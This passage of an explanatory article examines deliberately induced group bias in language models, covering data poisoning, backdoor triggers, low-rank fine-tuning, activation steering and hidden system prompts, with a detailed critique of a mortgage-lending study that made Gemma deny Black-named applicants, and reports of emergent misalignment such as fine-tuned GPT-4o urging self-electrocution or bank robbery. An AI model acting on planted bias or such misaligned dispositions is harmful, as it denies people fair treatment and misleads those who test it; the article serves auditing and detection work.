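# Deliberately induced bias for or against groups in language models, and how to detect it

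## What is deliberately induced group bias, and who could induce it?

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to continue or answer the text it receives. Companies and public bodies now use these models to screen job candidates, answer customers and check loan files. In such uses, a model can favour or disfavour people because of their nationality, religion, race or another group they belong to. This bias is usually unplanned. Group bias is deliberately induced when somebody changes the model, or the instructions and software around it, to make it treat one group better or worse.

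Suppose a lender uses a model to screen loan applications and receives two with the same income, debts, repayment history, loan size and type of residence permit. One applicant is Danish and the other is Peruvian. The original model approved both. Somebody has since altered it, and now it approves the Danish applicant and rejects the Peruvian one, with a letter that gives the level of debt as the reason. Nothing in the two files explains the different decisions, and neither applicant sees the other's file.

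The case is invented, but researchers run the same comparison on real data. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) gave a model each of a set of US mortgage applications twice, changing the neighbourhood but not the applicant's finances, which produced 8,373 pairs across five states. The neighbourhood's relative income and the minority share of its population change together, so a changed decision shows their combined effect, not the effect of race alone.

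### Induced and absorbed bias

A model has group-targeted bias if it consistently treats people or topics differently because of the group they belong to. The bias is *induced* if someone put it there on purpose, and *absorbed* if the model picked it up from ordinary training data.

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is an early example of a model with absorbed bias. For *Nationality Bias in Text Generation*, Venkit, Gautam and colleagues (2023) had it complete a half-sentence 100 times for each of 193 nationalities, and 100 times with no nationality named. A word-list program scored the emotional tone of each text from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). Texts about French people averaged 0.375. Texts about South Sudanese people averaged −0.728, and their most common adjectives included "dead", "illegal" and "poor". Scores rose with a country's wealth and number of internet users. The researchers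 attributed the bias to the training text, which came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and which over-represents people who are active online.

They also scored 50 English-language news articles for each nationality. The scores for France and South Sudan differed by about 0.33 in the articles and 1.10 in GPT-2's texts, so the model seems to have exaggerated a slant that journalists already had. It is harder to tell how far the model exaggerated its own training text, because the articles came from a separate news collection. A word-list program also marks "dead" as negative whether it appears in an insult or in a sympathetic account of a war.

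Newer models still absorb biases of this sort. *MortarBench* (2026) tests models on mortgage paperwork. Its researchers inserted a deposit into a bank statement, varied only the name attached to it, and asked which deposits might be of foreign origin. On average, the models picked out non-English names 58.3 percentage points more often than English ones. The researchers' own agent software cut that gap to 33.1 points. *Same question, different history* (2026) asked models in several languages about twenty disputes over which nation deserves credit for an achievement, such as movable-type printing. Models were more likely to credit a claimant when the question was in the language associated with that claimant. The odds were roughly 1.5 to 1.9 times as high, regardless of which single dispute was left out of the analysis.

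A tester who finds that a lender's model rejects more Peruvians has found group-targeted bias, but the rejections alone do not show whether somebody induced it. To find out, the tester needs an earlier copy of the model to compare, or records of what people did to it. Induced bias is also less constrained than bias absorbed from web text, because whoever plants it can pick a group about which web text shows no particular prejudice, and can limit the bias to circumstances that a routine test never reaches.

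### Unequal treatment and unequal outcomes

The wrong done to the Peruvian applicant is *disparate treatment*, which means treating two otherwise identical cases differently because of group membership. If *x* is everything in the file except the group, and D(*x*, *g*) is the decision on that file when the applicant belongs to group *g*, then disparate treatment occurs when D(*x*, *a*) differs from D(*x*, *b*). *Sociodemographic Bias in Language Models* (Gupta, Venkit and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 273 papers, uses the same idea to describe fairness: a decision is fair to a person if it would stay the same if that person belonged to a different group.

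Induced bias is different from unequal average outcomes, so comparing averages can suggest a bias where there is none or miss one entirely. Suppose every applicant must meet the same minimum income, and 70 of 100 applicants from group *a* meet it but only 50 of 100 from group *b* do. The approval rates differ by 20 points, but changing the group on any single file would not change the decision. Now suppose someone alters the model to reject ten qualified applicants from *b* and approve ten unqualified ones. The approval rate for *b* stays at 50%, but twenty people get a decision they would not have got as members of *a*.

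US lawyers call it *disparate impact* when a neutral-looking rule produces an unjustified gap between groups. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) gives the example of a screening model that selects men at a higher rate even though nobody programmed it to use gender. In Europe, disparate treatment is called direct discrimination and disparate impact is called indirect discrimination (*A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*, 2024).

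In US lending law, the role of intent depends on the type of discrimination. Disparate treatment is illegal "whether or not it results from a conscious intent to discriminate", according to *§ 1002.4 General rules*, a regulation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). A lender would therefore seem to gain little by showing that a supplier had altered the model without its knowledge. For neutral-looking criteria, however, intent has become decisive. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed disparate impact from the credit rules, but kept a ban on criteria that stand in for a protected group when someone designs or applies them to advantage or disadvantage people. So if a model marks down certain neighbourhoods, the rule may well apply only if someone planned the effect, rather than the model having picked it up in training. The change took effect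 on 21 July 2026, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), thinks it unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's reading of the law.

BankersOnline's *No Loans to Non-US Citizens, Disparate Treatment?* (2006) quotes an official interpretation under which refusing credit to someone for not being a US citizen is not in itself national-origin discrimination. Both applicants above are therefore foreigners with the same permit, because comparing a citizen with a non-citizen would mix the effect of citizenship with that of national origin.

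### What the bias can look like

Bias is easiest to count in yes-or-no decisions, but it can also appear in a model's tone, as with GPT-2, and do harm even when no decision is being made. Researchers often distinguish *allocative* bias, which withholds money, jobs or services, from *representational* bias, which portrays a group badly. The older research focuses heavily on gender. Gupta and colleagues found that nearly half of the papers they counted studied gender, while 7% studied nationality.

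Refusals can also be biased. A model might write a satirical sketch about one religion but decline to write the same sketch about another, and each refusal looks like ordinary caution when read alone. A study that ABC News reported in *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) found that major models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders. The study concerns leaders rather than groups, but it shows how a pattern of refusals can favour one side even when the model writes nothing hostile.

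Bias can also affect the quality of the model's work, so that one customer gets a thinner explanation or a more careless translation than another. The CFPB regulation counts such differences as disparate treatment. Its examples include giving men more comprehensive information than similarly situated women, and demanding more documents from a minority applicant. A tester who records only approvals and rejections will miss these differences.

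### How it gets in

Training sets a model's *weights*, billions of numbers that then stay the same whatever text the model processes. For each text, the model's layers use these weights to compute further numbers, called *activations*, which vary with the text. The activations at any one point form a vector, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some directions in that space correspond to recognisable concepts, such as a nationality, and researchers call these directions *features*. To find them, researchers often train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

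Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it further on a smaller dataset. *Narrow* fine-tuning uses a small dataset about one kind of task or content. *Low-rank* fine-tuning reduces how many numbers have to be trained. It leaves a large table of weights W unchanged and learns a correction, the product of two thin tables B and A, so the model runs with W + BA. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers, while a correction of rank four needs 8,000. The correction fits in a small separate file, and someone without a data centre can train one.

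Data poisoning also alters a model's weights, but the attacker does this by placing chosen examples in data that someone else will later use for training. Model builders collect text from many websites, which gives outsiders many places to put such examples, as NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its classification of attacks on AI. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), one model's output on African American English prompts became much more toxic at higher shares of poisoned data.

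*Activation steering* changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. While the model runs, software adds a chosen vector *v*, multiplied by a strength *α*, to the model's activations *h*, and the model continues from *h* + *αv*. The technique can be used to increase or reduce bias. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used it to lower six models' preference for Standard American English by 7% to 21%.

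*Noise Out, Bias In* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) used steering to add bias to a diffusion language model, which fills in a masked answer over many passes and does not have to write it word by word. The test questions gave too little information to choose between two people from different groups, so the right answer was to abstain. The model chose the targeted group 1.8 percentage points more often than the other without steering, and 16.7 points more often with it. Most of the effect depended on software that monitored the answer as it formed and adjusted the steering in response, a method that suits diffusion models but does not carry over directly to the more common models that write word by word. The attack left traces, since 7.8% of the outputs were invalid, compared with none before. But it did not change the model file or the user's prompt, so inspecting either would not have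 revealed it.

Inducing bias through hidden instructions takes the least skill. Most deployed models receive a *system prompt*, text that the builder or the deploying company places ahead of the user's message and that the user normally cannot see. This text can bias a model even when nobody intends it to. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) told six commercial models which of 50 demographic groups their audience belonged to, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message. All six described groups with more bias when the information was in the system prompt.

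Someone with access can also induce bias on purpose. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and video games. According to Newsday (2025), xAI said an employee had made an unauthorised change directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. People noticed because Grok kept raising the subject in unrelated conversations, and xAI made fixes the same day. The instruction might have lasted much longer if it had applied only to questions about South Africa.

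Such a condition, which switches on a planted behaviour, is called a *trigger*. It can be an exact string of characters, a word, a broad topic or a circumstance. In the loan case, the trigger could be Peruvian nationality alone, or Peruvian nationality combined with a request for a business loan. If it were the combination, a tester who tried only personal loans would find the two groups treated alike.

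### Who has the access

Each route demands control over something different, and that decides who could use it.

| Who | Likely routes | Access needed | What a tester can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside data supplier | Data poisoning | A way to add or change examples that someone else will train on | The builder's own testers: training data, weights, activations. Others: usually only inputs and outputs |
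| Model builder | Fine-tuning, and every other route | Control of data, training and weights | Outsiders: whatever the builder grants, usually inputs and outputs. If the weights are public: activations too, but seldom the training data |
| Company deploying the model | Hidden instructions; steering or fine-tuning if it has the means | Control of the system prompt; for steering, control of the software that runs the model | The company's testers: system prompts and logs. Users: only the answers |
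| Person holding open weights | Fine-tuning or steering, then offering the altered model to others | A copy of the weights and hardware to run it | With a downloaded copy: weights, activations and a comparison with the original. With a hosted service: only inputs and outputs |

An insider or an intruder can misuse the access that any of these positions gives, as the Grok employee did. NIST adds people who control documents that a model reads while it runs, since they can hide instructions there too.

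Studies of poisoning have mostly treated the model builder as the victim, but *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) treats the builder as the attacker. This matters for testing because the people who can see the most of the model then work for the party under suspicion. Completely separating the staff who build a model from the staff who examine it for bias would help, and *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) describes some US lenders that do this for their credit models.

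Auditors usually describe access by colour, but the terms vary between papers, so it is safer to ask which items a tester holds. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has logs and system prompts but nothing from inside the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "gray-box" for a partial view of the system's workings, such as some activation patterns, and puts logs and training data under a separate heading, "outside-the-box". An auditor with this second kind of access could look for signs of steering but never see a hidden instruction, which an auditor with the first kind could find without being able to check the model's internals for steering.

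*Frontier AI Auditing* finds that outside testers are often limited to sending queries and reading answers, at the developer's discretion. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) concludes that no single actor sees the whole of a complex system. However, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) argues that more test data or computing power may make an important audit possible even where a company refuses deeper access.

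## Can a model that treats two groups alike be turned against one of them?

In the loan example, somebody changed a model that had treated the Danish and the Peruvian applicant alike. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), two researchers at the Bank of England, tried something similar on real models in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, with race in place of nationality. They took a model that passed an ordinary fairness test on mortgage decisions, looked for traces of race in its activations, and tried to make it discriminate.

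### The model before anyone altered it

The researchers wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair gave the same credit score range, income, loan amount, US county and loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value), and differed only in the applicant's name. The name came from either a list of 15 names associated with Black people or a list of 15 associated with White people.

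Most of the experiments used Gemma-3-12B, a 48-layer open-weight model that Google had trained to follow instructions and avoid biased output. Software restricted the model to two answers, A for approve and B for deny. The model scores each answer and gives the one with the higher score, so the gap between the two scores shows how close a decision was.

Gemma approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. It gave different decisions on 22 of the 1,500 pairs, approving only the White-named applicant in 12 and only the Black-named applicant in 10. McNemar's test, which compares those two counts, showed no sign of unequal treatment (p = 0.83). The 95% interval for the gap in approval rates is roughly −0.5 to +0.7 percentage points, so a large average bias on these forms is unlikely.

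The average could still hide a bias, because the researchers combined incomes and loan amounts at random, and many of the resulting applications were probably too weak for any name to change the decision. The gap between the two scores can change even when the decision does not, and it did not differ significantly between the groups either. Qwen2.5-14B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta, treated the groups just as equally on the same applications.

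Other models have done worse on similar tasks. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used real loan applications and signalled race either openly or through names and locations. Several generations of models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, with larger gaps on riskier loans. A finding of equal treatment therefore applies to the particular models and forms tested, and a lender could not assume it for others.

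### The average difference between the groups

Two applicants can get the same decision even though the model computes something different for each of them. To look for such differences, Tripathy and Buckmann recorded Gemma's activations at the last position of each application's text. The model is about to write its answer at that point, and information from the whole application has had the chance to collect there. For each pair, they subtracted the White-named applicant's activations from the Black-named applicant's, and then averaged the results over all the pairs:

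μˡ = (1/N) Σᵢ (hˡᵢ,B − hˡᵢ,W)

Here hˡᵢ,B is the activation vector at layer *l* for the Black-named application in pair *i*, hˡᵢ,W is the vector for its White-named twin, and N is the number of pairs. The result, μˡ, is the *difference vector* for that layer.

Averaging removes what is specific to individual names. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the difference was (3, 5) in one pair and (3, −5) in another. The average is (3, 0). The first number remains because it changed the same way in both pairs, while the second cancels out. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the same effect in real steering data, where the average gets shorter as the individual differences disagree more in direction.

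Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the calculation with pairs in which both names were White-associated or both were Black-associated. These *placebo* vectors were much shorter, both in absolute terms and relative to the activations. Gemma evidently represents something common to the names on one list but not the other. It may not be race alone, since names also suggest age and social class.

The length of μˡ rises from close to zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then falls to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret the rise as the model amplifying a racial signal and the fall as a final safeguard that suppresses the signal before the model answers, but both changes have more ordinary explanations.

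Activations tend to get longer with depth, whatever the text is about. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) measured average lengths of roughly 940 at the first layer of a 46-layer Gemma model, 19,400 at layer 31 and 42,900 at the last. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found growth with depth in a much smaller Gemma model. In the mortgage study, the difference vector's length starts to climb at layer 24 and peaks at layer 46, but at both layers it was about 1% of the activations' length. The difference therefore seems to have grown roughly in proportion to the activations between those layers, although rounding to 1% could hide some amplification. The proportion also indicates influence better than the vector's length does, because each layer rescales its input before processing it.

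The fall in the last layer may come from how the software records activations. These models rescale their activations once more after the final layer, dividing them by their typical size and multiplying them by factors learned in training. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) examined Hugging Face's code for running open models, which Tripathy and Buckmann also used. For Qwen2 and Llama models, that code records the last entry after this rescaling and all the intermediate layers' entries before it. The paper did not check the code for Gemma 3. If that code works the same way, at least part of the drop from 1,200 to 8 comes from the rescaling.

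Another measurement in the mortgage study is also weak evidence against the idea of a safeguard. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors, ignoring their lengths, and equals 1 when they point the same way. Between the activations for paired applications, it stayed close to 1 through most of the model and dipped in the last layer. If that layer were erasing the difference between the groups, the paired activations should become more alike there. The evidence is weak because cosine similarity also reflects differences unrelated to race.

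### Pushing the activations towards the other group

A model can represent something without using it in a decision. To find out whether the difference vector could affect approvals, Tripathy and Buckmann used it for activation steering:

h̃ˡ = hˡ + *d* · α · μˡ

Here h̃ˡ is the steered activation, α is again the strength, and the direction *d* is +1 to push towards the Black average and −1 to push towards the White average. The researchers tried every second layer, with strengths from 5 to 40, on 100 of the pairs. The unaltered model approved 32 of the White-named applicants and 31 of the Black-named ones.

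| Applicants | Pushed towards | Effect in Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| White-named, approved (32) | Black average | Almost all became denials at strength 40 in layers 18 to 24 |
| Black-named, approved (31) | White average | Much weaker, by the study's overall account |
| White-named, denied (68) | Black average | Few became approvals |
| Black-named, denied (69) | White average | Few became approvals |

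Intervening in early or late layers had little effect. When the intervention was in the sensitive middle layers, Gemma rejected nearly every White-named applicant it had previously approved, though their applications had not changed. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model has a latent racial bias that works mainly in one direction.

Of the other two models, Qwen2.5 showed the reverse of Gemma's asymmetry. Steering was most effective on applications with Black-associated names, and in later layers. In Llama-3.1, steering produced no reliable flips. At the layers where it had an effect, the combined probability of the answers A and B fell below one half, which means that Llama would more often have written something else if it had not been restricted to those two answers. The researchers suspect that the model's smaller size is the cause, but steering too strongly would produce much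 the same result.

### How large was the push?

The main weakness of this result is that it comes from one form, 30 names and a strength that had to be raised to 40 before nearly everyone was denied, so it is hard to know how far it extends beyond those conditions. The small sample of 32 applications is a lesser problem. If all 32 had flipped, the true rate for applications of this kind would very probably be above 89%.

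At strength 1, the formula adds the average difference that changing the name makes to the activations. The ordinary paired test had already covered that change in 1,500 pairs, and the decision differed in 22 of them. At strength 40, the formula adds 40 times as much. Since the difference vector is about 1% of the size of the activations, the researchers were adding a vector about 40% as large as the activation itself, which is a larger change than any applicant's name produces.

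Steering research commonly uses high steering strengths. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tests strengths up to 100% of the activation's length. But it expresses strength as a fraction of that length because a fixed multiplier can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), which steers race and gender in decision tasks, scales its vectors on a separate set of examples before using them.

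Unscaled steering strengths can produce spurious patterns. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered models of different sizes towards concepts such as Paris. With raw strengths and a fixed layer, larger models appeared easier to steer. This trend disappeared when the researchers scaled the strength to the activations, or when they corrected either of two other measurement choices. The concepts still steered the models, so only the difference between models was spurious.

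This matters most for Tripathy and Buckmann's *cross-layer* experiment, which tested whether the difference vectors from late layers, where steering had failed, still carried information that could affect a decision. They inserted vectors from layers 40, 42, 44 and 46 at layer 24, where steering had worked. The vector from layer 46 flipped all 32 approvals at strength 10, and the vectors from layers 44 and 46 outperformed layer 24's own. They concluded that the model keeps amplifying a strong racial signal while learning not to use it.

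However, the vector from layer 46 is also the longest, and the study does not report adjusting the vectors to equal length. If that vector were four times as long as the one from layer 24, adding it at strength 10 would be as large a change as adding the layer 24 vector at strength 40. The experiment shows that vectors from late layers can still change decisions when inserted at earlier layers, but it cannot show that they carry a stronger racial signal, because the vectors also differed in length.

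The placebo test has the same gap. The within-race vectors flipped far fewer approvals, as expected if race matters. But they were also much shorter, so they changed the model's activations less at the same steering strength. Scaling them to the length of the between-race vector would have separated the effect of race from the effect of length.

### Did the direction matter?

A standard way to test whether an effect comes from a vector's direction or just its size is to add random vectors of the same length. The mortgage study reports no such test, and other studies suggest that random vectors might or might not have had a similar effect. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) used a vector to make Gemma-2-9B explain things through analogies. Random vectors of equal length had no effect, and subtracting the real vector reduced the use of analogies. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which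 switched models between Chinese and English, random vectors were usually much weaker than the real ones, but they still shifted some larger Qwen models noticeably towards English. The effect of random vectors seems to depend on the model, so researchers have to measure it each time.

Tripathy and Buckmann's reversed pushes are a partial substitute. The vector has the same length whether it pushes towards Black or towards White, and only its sign changes. If approved Black-named applicants mostly kept their approvals under a push that made the model deny White-named applicants it had approved, then the size of the push alone cannot explain the denials. The study is least clear on this point, because its detailed account describes two of the four tests identically, as tests on denied Black-named applicants.

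Even a clear result would not establish what the direction represents. Almost any vector will, by chance, shift the model slightly toward one answer, and multiplying the vector by 40 magnifies that shift. This would explain the opposite asymmetries in Gemma and Qwen2.5 at least as well as a racial prejudice that both models absorbed from similar text. The small number of flips among denied applicants is also weak evidence about race. The model denied more than two thirds of these applicants to begin with, and many of them may have been too far from approval for any push to change the decision.

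The answer letters add to the problem, because A always meant approve and B always meant deny. An earlier version of Gemma, not yet trained to follow instructions, approved every application. The researchers attributed this to A being the more common letter in its training text. A vector that merely weakened a preference for the letter A would also turn approvals into denials. Swapping the letters on half the applications would have tested for this.

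Researchers can also test a vector on unrelated questions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) asked a model whether a concept had been inserted into its activations. Inserting any vector might simply make the model answer yes more often, so the researchers inserted the same vectors while asking other yes-or-no questions, and found no increase in yes answers. The mortgage study has no such test. If its vector also made Gemma reject grant proposals or restaurant bookings that mention no names, the vector would be making Gemma more likely to say no in general.

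Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, found a similar confusion in attempts to reduce bias by steering. They used BBQ, a standard set of questions about people from different groups. When the correct answer is "unknown", the usual bias score is how often the model names somebody multiplied by how strongly its choices favour the stereotype. Steering can therefore improve the score just by making the model name people less often. In one Qwen model, steering lowered the score on these questions in all 11 categories of group. On questions where the text did identify the right person, it lowered the stereotyped preference in only 8 categories, and raised it for religion. Similarly, steering in the mortgage study may have changed how readily Gemma approves anybody.

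Tripathy and Buckmann pushed each group only towards the other. To test directly whether the vector lowers approvals for both groups, they could also have pushed the approved Black-named applicants further in the Black direction. If those applicants had lost their loans too, a lender that applied the vector to every application would approve fewer people without treating the races differently. To discriminate with such a vector, somebody would have to add software that selects which applicants to steer.

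### What a latent bias could be

If a model's decisions are fair until an intervention makes them unfair, the bias may not have been in the model beforehand. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that adding a steering vector produces, with probability one, activations that no prompt can produce. The possible prompts form an enormous list, and each prompt produces one set of activations. The activations that prompts can produce are therefore scattered points in a continuous space, and steering moves the model off these points. The researchers warn against treating successful steering as evidence that a user could get the same behaviour with a prompt.

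The theorem is only a limited objection to the mortgage study because it concerns exact matches between activations. It applies however weak the steering is, and different activations can easily lead to the same denial. Tripathy and Buckmann also found that reworded instructions could make Gemma treat the two groups differently without any steering.

How much force it takes to turn a model against a group is more useful to know than whether it can be done. Any glass will break if hit hard enough, and a fragile one breaks more easily than others. A claim of latent bias could likewise depend on how easily the model's decisions change. Let *c* be the smallest push, as a fraction of the activation's length, that turns half of the approvals into denials. If *c* is much smaller in the racial direction than in random directions, the model is unusually sensitive to race. If it is about the same,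 the experiment shows only that large disturbances change decisions. A low *c* would be most worrying if it were close to the roughly 1% shift that actually changing a name produces.

In their study with Chen, Wu and Zhao ask for much the same evidence before anyone claims that a direction has a causal role: pushes scaled to the activations, a control direction that reverses the effect, random directions that do not produce it, and a layer and strength chosen on separate data. These controls also matter for policy. Tripathy and Buckmann propose that regulators could require AI vendors to show that inserting difference vectors for race, gender or age does not systematically alter decisions. Unless the rule fixed the size of the push and required a comparison with random vectors, a vendor's result could depend mostly on the strength the tester chose.

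The researchers also searched four layers for a racial feature, using published sparse autoencoders made for Gemma 3. They estimated how each feature's activity changed with the race associated with the name, after accounting for credit score, income, location and the loan. The features that changed most had no recognisable connection with race.

Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that the model may spread racial information over many features, or that their autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, were too small to isolate it. The signal may also have been too weak, because an autoencoder only approximates the activations it describes, and a difference of about 1% could easily be lost in the approximation error. Whatever the reason, a tester who searched this model for a racial feature and found none would have learned little about whether someone could make it discriminate.

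### Training a few thousand numbers

The clearest evidence that an even-handed model can be turned against one group comes from fine-tuning. Tripathy and Buckmann added a low-rank correction of rank one, the smallest possible, to one layer of Gemma. It had 5,888 trainable numbers, about one for every two million weights in the model. They trained it on 500 pairs of applications, rewarding it for lowering the approval of Black-named applicants while keeping the approval of White-named applicants close to its original level.

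All three training runs produced a consistent bias against the Black-named applicants. The researchers measured it on 500 pairs with new names and financial details, so the model had not simply memorised whom to reject. The computing cost less than a dollar. Stored at two bytes per number, the correction would take about 12 kilobytes.

This experiment shows that an even-handed model can be turned against a group. Unlike the steering experiment, it produced a single altered model whose decisions amount to disparate treatment, without anyone having to sort the applicants first. The correction applies to every application in the same way, and the applicants' names determine whom it harms.

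This result does not show that Gemma was already prejudiced. The training taught it to link the names with denial, so it only had to tell the two kinds of name apart, which the difference vector shows it can do. Tripathy and Buckmann describe their result as overriding the model's fairness training, but they do not report a useful comparison, which would be to train the same number of weights to reject White-named applicants, or applicants from an arbitrary set of counties. If Gemma learned those biases just as well, the experiment would have measured how easily it learns any rule of this kind.

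They also argue that testing a model's outputs is not enough to show that it is safe. The fine-tuned copy only partly supports this. Its bias has no trigger and appears across ordinary applications, so the test that the original Gemma passed would expose it immediately. A lender would miss the bias if it tested the original model and then deployed the altered copy without testing again.

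## How far does narrow fine-tuning spread beyond what it taught?

Tripathy and Buckmann deliberately rewarded Gemma for rejecting applicants with Black-sounding names. A model can also become biased from fine-tuning examples that mention no group, because fine-tuning sometimes changes behaviour on topics far from those in the examples.

Betley and colleagues found the best-known case of this spread in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a quick way to make money. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for cases like this, where training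 on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

Fine-tuning on bad advice can cause broad misalignment, just as fine-tuning on insecure code can. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the insecure-code result at OpenAI, then repeated it with wrong answers to questions about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and four other subjects. Every set of wrong answers produced a broadly misaligned model, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice, which makes the problem harder to catch by reading the data.

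### Why a narrow lesson can have a broad result

A set of training examples usually fits more than one rule. Suppose a lender fine-tunes a model on old files that include many refusals of business loans to Peruvians. The model could fit those refusals by learning to refuse business loans to Peruvians, to refuse Peruvians any loan, or to distrust applicants from poorer countries. Training reduces the model's error on the examples, and rules that give the same answer on every example have the same error, even if they differ elsewhere. Which rule the model learns therefore depends on which is easiest to learn given what it already knows.

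*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) describes a harmless-looking example from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, 2025), in which a model trained to give bird names from the 19th century began to act as if it lived in that century. The old names fit both a rule about birds and a rule about what year it is. A model that learns the second rule could also take on the period's attitudes to women or foreigners.

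Wang and colleagues looked for such a broad disposition inside GPT-4o. They gave the model the same prompts before and after fine-tuning, and used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find the 1,000 whose average activity had risen most. They then steered the model with each of these and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding one of them, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. They capped the steering strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent, which makes it less likely that they mistook a damaged model for a malicious one.

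They had trained the autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's original training, so the feature probably existed before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) makes a stronger case for this, because its directions come from a model not yet misaligned. If the disposition is already there, fine-tuning only has to strengthen it, which may be easier than teaching the model a rule that applies only to Python.

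### From economics to opinions about race

Researchers already knew by 2023 that fine-tuning can change how a model talks about groups. That year, Wald and Pfahler used it as a research tool in *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*. They trained six copies of a small model, GPT-Neo, on text from six online communities, including a stock-trading forum, a Christian forum and a Muslim forum. They then gave each copy the same half-finished posts, varying only the group mentioned, and compared the tone and toxicity of the replies. The copies differed in both the kind and the strength of their bias. However, each was trained on between 1.5 and 2.8 million posts and replies, some of which were presumably about the groups tested, so the models may simply have repeated their training text.

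Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, largely ruled out that explanation. They wrote 200 questions about economics and had another model answer each one from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced position. The answers were dry and defensible, kept to economics, named no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers.

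When asked what it thought about Black people, the right-leaning copy replied that "remaining disparities primarily reflect differences in acquired skills and preferences" rather than continuing discrimination. A copy trained to prefer classical music answered a similar question about transgender people by stating that chromosomes determine a person's sex. Another copy, trained on 62 right-leaning answers about practical business and finance, remarked that the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery, "hit a nerve".

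To find out how common such changes were, the researchers measured two things. *Breadth* is the range of subjects on which the model's position moves. A judge model gives each answer a lean score *s* between 0 and 1, and the shift on a prompt *p* along a dimension *k*, such as social values, is

Δₖ(p) = s̄ₖ(p, fine-tuned) − s̄ₖ(p, original)

where the bar means an average over repeated answers and a negative number means a move to the right. Across subjects other than economics, the right-leaning copy moved by −0.186 on average and the left-leaning copy by +0.168. The shift even reached everyday subjects such as holiday plans and food. A set of control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely moved.

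*Amplification* is how much further fine-tuning shifts a model's answers than showing it examples in a prompt does. To measure it, the researchers put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt and asked the same questions. On economics, the prompted model moved nearly as far as the fine-tuned one. On other subjects, it usually moved in the same direction but less far, and sometimes hardly at all. A company could therefore use a prompt to preview what its data might do without fine-tuning a model, but a small shift in the prompted model would be weak evidence that fine-tuning would also have a small effect.

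Training on 50 ordinary business answers about hiring, performance reviews and workplace conflict, written in the style of a diversity-minded consultant, moved the model left by 0.152, about 90% as far as the left-leaning economics set did. An employer might train on such answers just to teach a model its house style.

Part of what the right-leaning copy learned looks like a general tendency to say extreme things. Its score for extreme content rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on hard-right questions, but also from 0.11 to 0.31 on hard-left ones. Part of the shift may also be word association. When the researchers asked 160 questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork, right-trained models chose right, clockwise or starboard about 54% of the time, compared with 47% for the original. The effect on an outside survey benchmark was small. The partisan score went from 0.05 to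 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training.

The lean score also rates one answer at a time, so it cannot show disparate treatment. If a model speaks coldly of Black people, a tester would still have to compare its decisions on a Black applicant and a white applicant with matching finances to know whether it treats them differently.

### Answers that are right for cattle and wrong for people

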